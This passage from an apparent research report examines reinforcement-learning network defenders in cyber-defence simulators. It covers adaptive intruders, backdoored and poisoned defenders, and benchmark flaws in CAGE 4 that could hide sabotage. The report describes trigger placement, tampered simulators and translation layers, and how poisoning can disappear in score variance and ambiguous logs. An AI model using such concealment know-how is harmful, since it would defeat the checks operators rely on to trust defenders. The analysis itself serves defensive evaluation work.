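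The BAE Systems method cut exploitability from 39.52 to −12.50 in CAGE-2, and by 81% in another simulator, PrimAITE. These figures depend on how well the intruder searched, so a low score is reassuring only if the search was strong. In the Trident experiments, the PPO intruder did worse against H-MARL4 than the stock script did, so H-MARL4's exploitability was below zero by this measure. Trident then more than doubled H-MARL4's loss.

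*Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022) also measures exploitability over 500 rounds in which both sides learn, and tests the resulting strategies in simulation and on an emulated system. *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* (2025) trains a defender towards an equilibrium that should hold against any adversary. But the improvement it reports is against the scripted CAGE-2 intruder that already knows the network, so the wider claim is largely untested.

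Retraining an existing defender has produced smaller gains. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against Wrecker in three runs, which recovered averages of 26, 72 and 109 of the 928 points KEEP had lost to Wrecker. When they trained against a milder version of Wrecker, two of three runs left the defender worse than before. They kept the original learning rates, so a better-designed procedure might recover more. Masukawa and colleagues did not train any defender against Trident's intruders.

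Miles points out that military defenders may be deployed where poor connectivity or security rules prevent retraining, so they need to be robust beforehand. Training against intruders that someone else supplies could also let the supplier plant a backdoor in the defender, as *Fox in the Henhouse* describes.

### Adaptive intruders and planted backdoors compared

An adaptive intruder needs no access to the defender's training, software or weights, but it does need somewhere to practise. Meijer's intruder practised for 2 million steps against the frozen defender, which would take years on a live network and set off alerts throughout. In practice, the attacker therefore needs a copy of the defender and a simulator. Meijer suggests that the defender might be a commercial product, which an attacker could buy. Keeping the defender private would not be enough, because Wrecker's results show that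 a blunter attack can work without this practice.

An intruder who knows a backdoor's trigger needs no practice. In the earlier CAGE-2 calculation, the defender lost 77 points when a trigger kept it idle for ten steps. Meijer's defender lost about 96 points more against the intruder than against the script that knows the network, but the intruder needed a whole episode to cause that loss and failed to disrupt the server 59% of the time. The two figures come from different defenders, and the 77 assumes that the backdoor works every time. They suggest that the advantage of a backdoor is control over when the defender fails, since an adaptive intruder can cause losses of a similar size.

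An operator can run Wrecker or a Trident-style search before deployment and see an unpoisoned defender lose, but a backdoored defender could pass the same tests unless the intruder happened to produce the trigger. A search might find a trigger made of the intruder's own moves, but not one that only the software encoding the observations can produce.

A backdoor may add little against the defenders tested so far, because an attacker can already multiply their losses by six with a modified script. It would be more useful against a defender that had trained against strong intruders, since the easier attacks would no longer work. General poisoning probably adds least, though it may be hard to recognise. An operator can see from a poor red-team score that a defender is weak, but not whether it was sabotaged, because an honestly trained defender can be just as weak.

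## What simulator scores and deployment records can show

Red-team tests show how well a defender performs in a simulator. Years of service on real networks would show how well it handles real intrusions, but no learned defender seems to have such a record, and production systems still rely on playbooks. As of November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no RL-trained defender in production, and the surveys they cite describe the field as still at the research stage.

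If no learned defenders are used in production, nobody can have poisoned one there, so a lack of reported incidents would not show that the attack is difficult. Researchers' knowledge of these defenders comes from simulators and from trials on emulated networks, where virtual machines run real operating systems and services.

### Trials on emulated networks

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* reports a trial on 37 virtual machines. All the earlier trials the team found used fewer than ten. The team trained defenders in a simulator, then ran them on the emulated network, where simulated users worked while an automated intruder attacked for two hours. The defender could power off a machine or block its traffic to other subnets. One learned defender consistently beat a hand-written rule, which stopped the intruder but disrupted the network by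 reacting to every alert. Five people experienced in reading logs did better than any of the agents, which handled false alarms badly.

These defenders learned only in the simulator, so false readings on the emulated network could not have poisoned them. But the set-up adds a program that translates real alerts into the simulator's format and the defender's choices into commands. An attacker who altered this program could show the defender a trigger without tampering with the defender or any sensor.

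Unlike the defenders in the earlier trials, this one can also handle added or removed machines without retraining. A poisoner therefore has fewer training runs to corrupt, but a backdoor planted once could last longer. The trigger could not depend on a machine's name, because the defender observes only each machine's type and its relations to other machines.

A backdoor planted in a simulator is useful to an attacker only if it still works on a real network. The evidence so far concerns the transfer of ordinary skills rather than backdoors. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved trained attack agents between simulators without further training. Agents that won 60.5% of the time in their original simulator won 45.2% in another, and agents moved between closely matched simulators performed as well as before. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*,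 Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) report that a UK defence programme, after a great deal of engineering, had some success in moving a defender from the PrimAITE simulator to a system of virtual machines and hardware. If complex skills partly survive such moves, a simple response to a trigger plausibly could too, as long as the trigger looks the same in both places.

### Learning in a running network

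An operator could avoid the simulator by training the defender on the network itself. Du and Kiekintveld (2026) come closest to this in *FOE-Dreamer*. Their test bed, which they call an "operational network", is an emulation of eight hosts with real software, scripted users and two scripted intruders. Every five seconds, the defender isolates or reboots a machine, monitors it more closely, sets a decoy or waits.

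After three days of training on eight copies of the network, the defender lost an average of 48 points per episode to a cautious intruder and 38 to a bolder one. Against the same intruders, a hand-written rule lost 138 and 88, and the better of two standard RL methods lost 102 and 76. Du and Kiekintveld leave deployment on a production network for future work and exclude policy poisoning from their threat model.

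The defender learns quickly because it builds a predictive model of the network from stored experience and practices mostly inside that model. The stored experience contains the defender's readings, actions and rewards, along with the intruder's true actions, which the test bed records and the defender learns to predict.

Training this way removes the risk of a dishonest simulator developer but lets the network's own activity into the training data, and an outsider can easily influence some of that activity. The readings include a count of alerts on each machine, and malformed requests to a public web server raise alerts, so an attacker could inflate some counts without controlling a sensor. On a production network, nobody would know the intruder's true actions. An operator who staged attacks to get that information would have to trust whoever wrote the attack scripts.

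With this method, eight copies acting every five seconds for three days produce at most about 415,000 steps. The successful CAGE-2 backdoor required 50,000 altered steps. That would be 12% of the total here instead of 1%, and much easier to notice. But the defender reuses its stored experience many times through the predictive model, so each false record might do more damage than in ordinary training. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is larger.

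### What a CAGE 4 score contains

Simulator scores remain the main way to compare defenders. Rice and colleagues examined what those scores measure in CAGE 4, again using KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Their copy of KEEP scored −191.34 (published score −193.68) and their copy of H-MARL Expert scored −131.34 (published score −129.53), so the problems they found do not come from a faulty reproduction.

In CAGE 4, restoring a machine (the Restore action) takes five steps and removing an intruder takes three. If an agent orders a new action while the previous one is still running, the simulator discards the order without reporting an error. If the discarded order was a Restore, the team still loses one point. The documented observation does not include whether the agent is busy.

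KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid this problem because their own code checks whether an agent is busy. Rice and colleagues switched off those checks and ran 100 episodes with each defender.

| Defender | Score with the check | Score without it | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 99.58 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 |

For H-MARL Expert, the simulator carried out the same actions in both cases in every episode. The defender's loss doubled although nothing on the network had changed.

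Even with the checks on, the penalty for restorations accounts for 41.4% of KEEP's loss and 40.3 points of the 50.9-point gap between the two defenders. The challenge's published reward tables do not list this penalty. A poisoned defender that ordered ten fewer restorations per episode would lose ten fewer points, which could offset some of the harm it did elsewhere.

The challenge's log could also hide a backdoor that makes an agent do nothing. The log records "Sleep" both when an agent is busy and when it chooses to wait. H-MARL Expert's five agents are busy for about 1,308 of their combined 2,500 turns per episode, so an extra "Sleep" would not stand out. To detect the backdoor, a reader would have to work out from the length of earlier actions whether the agent had been free to act.

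The maintainers intended the simulator to discard these orders, and the code is public. But Rice and colleagues know of no earlier report that the simulator penalizes agents for discarded restorations, though the benchmark dates from 2024. Daze, the tampered-simulator attack, also works by ignoring an agent's orders. Public code is therefore a weaker safeguard against such an attack than it seems, because a broadly similar rule can go largely unexamined for two years.

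### How much a score varies by chance

A policy such as KEEP gives each action a probability, and the software then draws an action according to those probabilities. The CAGE 4 evaluation script fixes the random seed of the network scenario but not the seed of these draws. Two runs of the same defender on the same 100 scenarios can therefore give different scores.

Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same scenarios to separate the two sources of variation. The standard deviation was 59.39 points between runs of the same scenario and 21.03 points between scenarios. The share of the variance that comes from the policy's own draws is

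59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%.

These runs differed by up to 14.9 points, although they used the same policy and scenarios. Six runs against Wrecker, the audit's more damaging intruder, differed by up to 89.3 points.

How the software chooses an action matters even more. KEEP scored −187 when the software drew actions at random and −552 when it always took the most probable one. This setting would also affect a backdoor whose trigger makes waiting likely but not certain. A defender that always took the most probable action would wait every time, while random draws would often interrupt the run of idle steps that an intruder needs.

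Scores also vary between training runs. Rice and colleagues repaired two faults in KEEP's published training code and trained the defender from scratch three times, each with a different random seed. After 2,000 updates, the scores were −316.7, −218.7 and −190.0, a spread of 126.7 points. Only the best run matched the released defender. Two of the three were still improving when training stopped, so part of the spread may reflect how quickly each run learned.

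### What this variation could hide

The audit did not study poisoning, and there seems to be no published backdoor test in CAGE 4, so the implications for poisoning are inferred from the audit's figures. To stay hidden, a poisoned agent only needs to score close to clean agents, so the more clean agents' scores vary, the more damage a poisoner can do undetected.

The variation in evaluation is easier to deal with. A score over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so two such scores would have to differ by about 17 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. An operator would need to run each defender for about 620 episodes to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10-point loss, and a simulator can provide that many.

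The variation in training is harder to overcome, because each new data point requires a whole training run. A backdoored version of KEEP that scored −250 would fall well inside the range of the three unpoisoned runs. An operator whose run ended at −317 because of general poisoning would also have good reason to blame the random seed.

An operator could retrain a defender many times to learn the normal range of its scores, but this measures only random variation between training runs. If every run used the same corrupted simulator or training library, all of them could acquire the same backdoor and their scores would be similar. Even on a benchmark with no noise, a good score is weak evidence that a defender is clean, because a perfectly stealthy backdoor leaves the score unchanged.

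Retraining also cannot confirm how a released defender was made unless its developers publish the full training procedure. KEEP's code repository does not record how long the released version trained, and its training program builds a slightly smaller neural network than the released one. Rice and colleagues do not suggest tampering, but an outsider who retrained KEEP and got a different result could not tell whether the cause was chance, an unrecorded setting or an altered file.

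Rice and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a score also report the code version, the random seeds, the intruder, how they counted actions and a fingerprint of the weights file. They checked five published sets of CAGE 4 results, and none fully reported even the four basic points: which defender was tested, how the researchers sampled its actions, what they scored and which intruder it faced. The four teams that ranked above KEEP in the challenge released neither code nor weights, so nobody outside those teams can examine the highest-scoring defenders.

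### Faults in the wider field

Similar problems occur beyond CAGE 4. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers for the 11 faults and found at least two in every paper. They chose the papers from an initial 1,603, keeping work from 2018 to 2025 that appeared in leading venues or attracted many citations. Two reviewers checked each paper.

| Fault | Papers affected, fully or partly |
|---|---|
| No clear evidence that training had settled on a stable policy | 71% |
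| Training settings missing | 68% |
| Too little analysis of variation between training runs | 67% |
| Partial information treated as complete | 61% |
| Learning problem not fully described | 59% |
| Changing conditions, such as an adapting intruder, not handled | 55% |
| Gains not clearly due to the learned policy | 50% |
| Incomplete case for using RL | 44% |
| Oversimplified environment | 41% |
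| Learning problem does not match the security task | 35% |
| Requirements that a real system could not meet | 29% |

Only seven of the 66 papers concern autonomous network defence, and the review excluded systems with several cooperating agents, such as the CAGE 4 teams, so the percentages describe RL in security generally. The three most common faults are also the most useful to a poisoner. Nobody can repeat a run without the training settings, or know what an unpoisoned defender should score without several runs. A defender that had not finished learning may also behave erratically for reasons unrelated to tampering.

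McFadden and colleagues also measured how much worse unpoisoned defenders do when conditions differ from training, using MiniCAGE, a lightweight version of CAGE-2. Defenders trained to move before the intruder lost an average of 17.2 points when they did and 72.7 when the intruder moved first. Defenders trained against the intruder that heads straight for the critical server lost 19.0 points against it and 104.1 against the one that explores. An operator who saw losses this large soon after deployment might suspect a backdoor, but a change in timing or tactics would be enough to explain them.

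They recommend at least five training runs for each result, and 20 or more for stronger claims. This would make it easier to distinguish a poisoned defender from one that scored poorly by chance, provided that the runs did not share a corrupted component.

### Which improvements would help or hinder a poisoner

Hicks and colleagues drew up guidelines for better training environments from a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists. The guidelines are meant to help defenders work on real networks, but several would also change what a poisoner could do.

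Hicks and colleagues warn against "magic" observations, which a simulator can supply but no real monitoring tool could. The 53rd value, used as the trigger in the CAGE-2 backdoor test, had the same weakness because no sensor produced it. If designers built observations only from the output of real tools, a poisoner would have to make the trigger out of alerts that those tools can raise. Hicks and colleagues also note that irrelevant readings may give attackers more to work with. Removing those readings would leave fewer places to put a trigger without depriving the defender of useful information.

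They recommend checking a simulator's behaviour against real or emulated machines. This could expose a simulator like Daze's, because a real network would carry out the orders that Daze ignores. But the check would have to include triggered states, and an operator who doesn't know the trigger would be unlikely to produce one.

Another recommendation is to examine a defender's actions as well as its score, such as by recording which machines it acts on and how often it takes each action. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) did this for the first- and third-placed defenders in CAGE-2. About 56% of the winner's actions were attempts to remove an intruder, but only about one in 200 of those attempts targeted a machine where removal could work. Both defenders also often restored machines, which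 loses one point, when removal would have lost none.

This kind of analysis could reveal a poisoned defender that neglects one server or wastes its turns even when no trigger is present. The results would be hard to interpret, though, because the winner's normal behaviour was already strange. A defender can waste more than half its turns on removals and still win, so a poisoner could disguise a good deal of inaction as the same kind of habit.

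Some of the guidelines would create new opportunities for attack. Hicks and colleagues recommend training defenders against varied intruders that learn, including some driven by language models, because defenders trained against a fixed script tend to be brittle. An operator who downloaded such an intruder would be exposed to the attack in *Fox in the Henhouse*, where the training opponent plants the backdoor. Training the intruder in-house would avoid this but require more computing and expertise.
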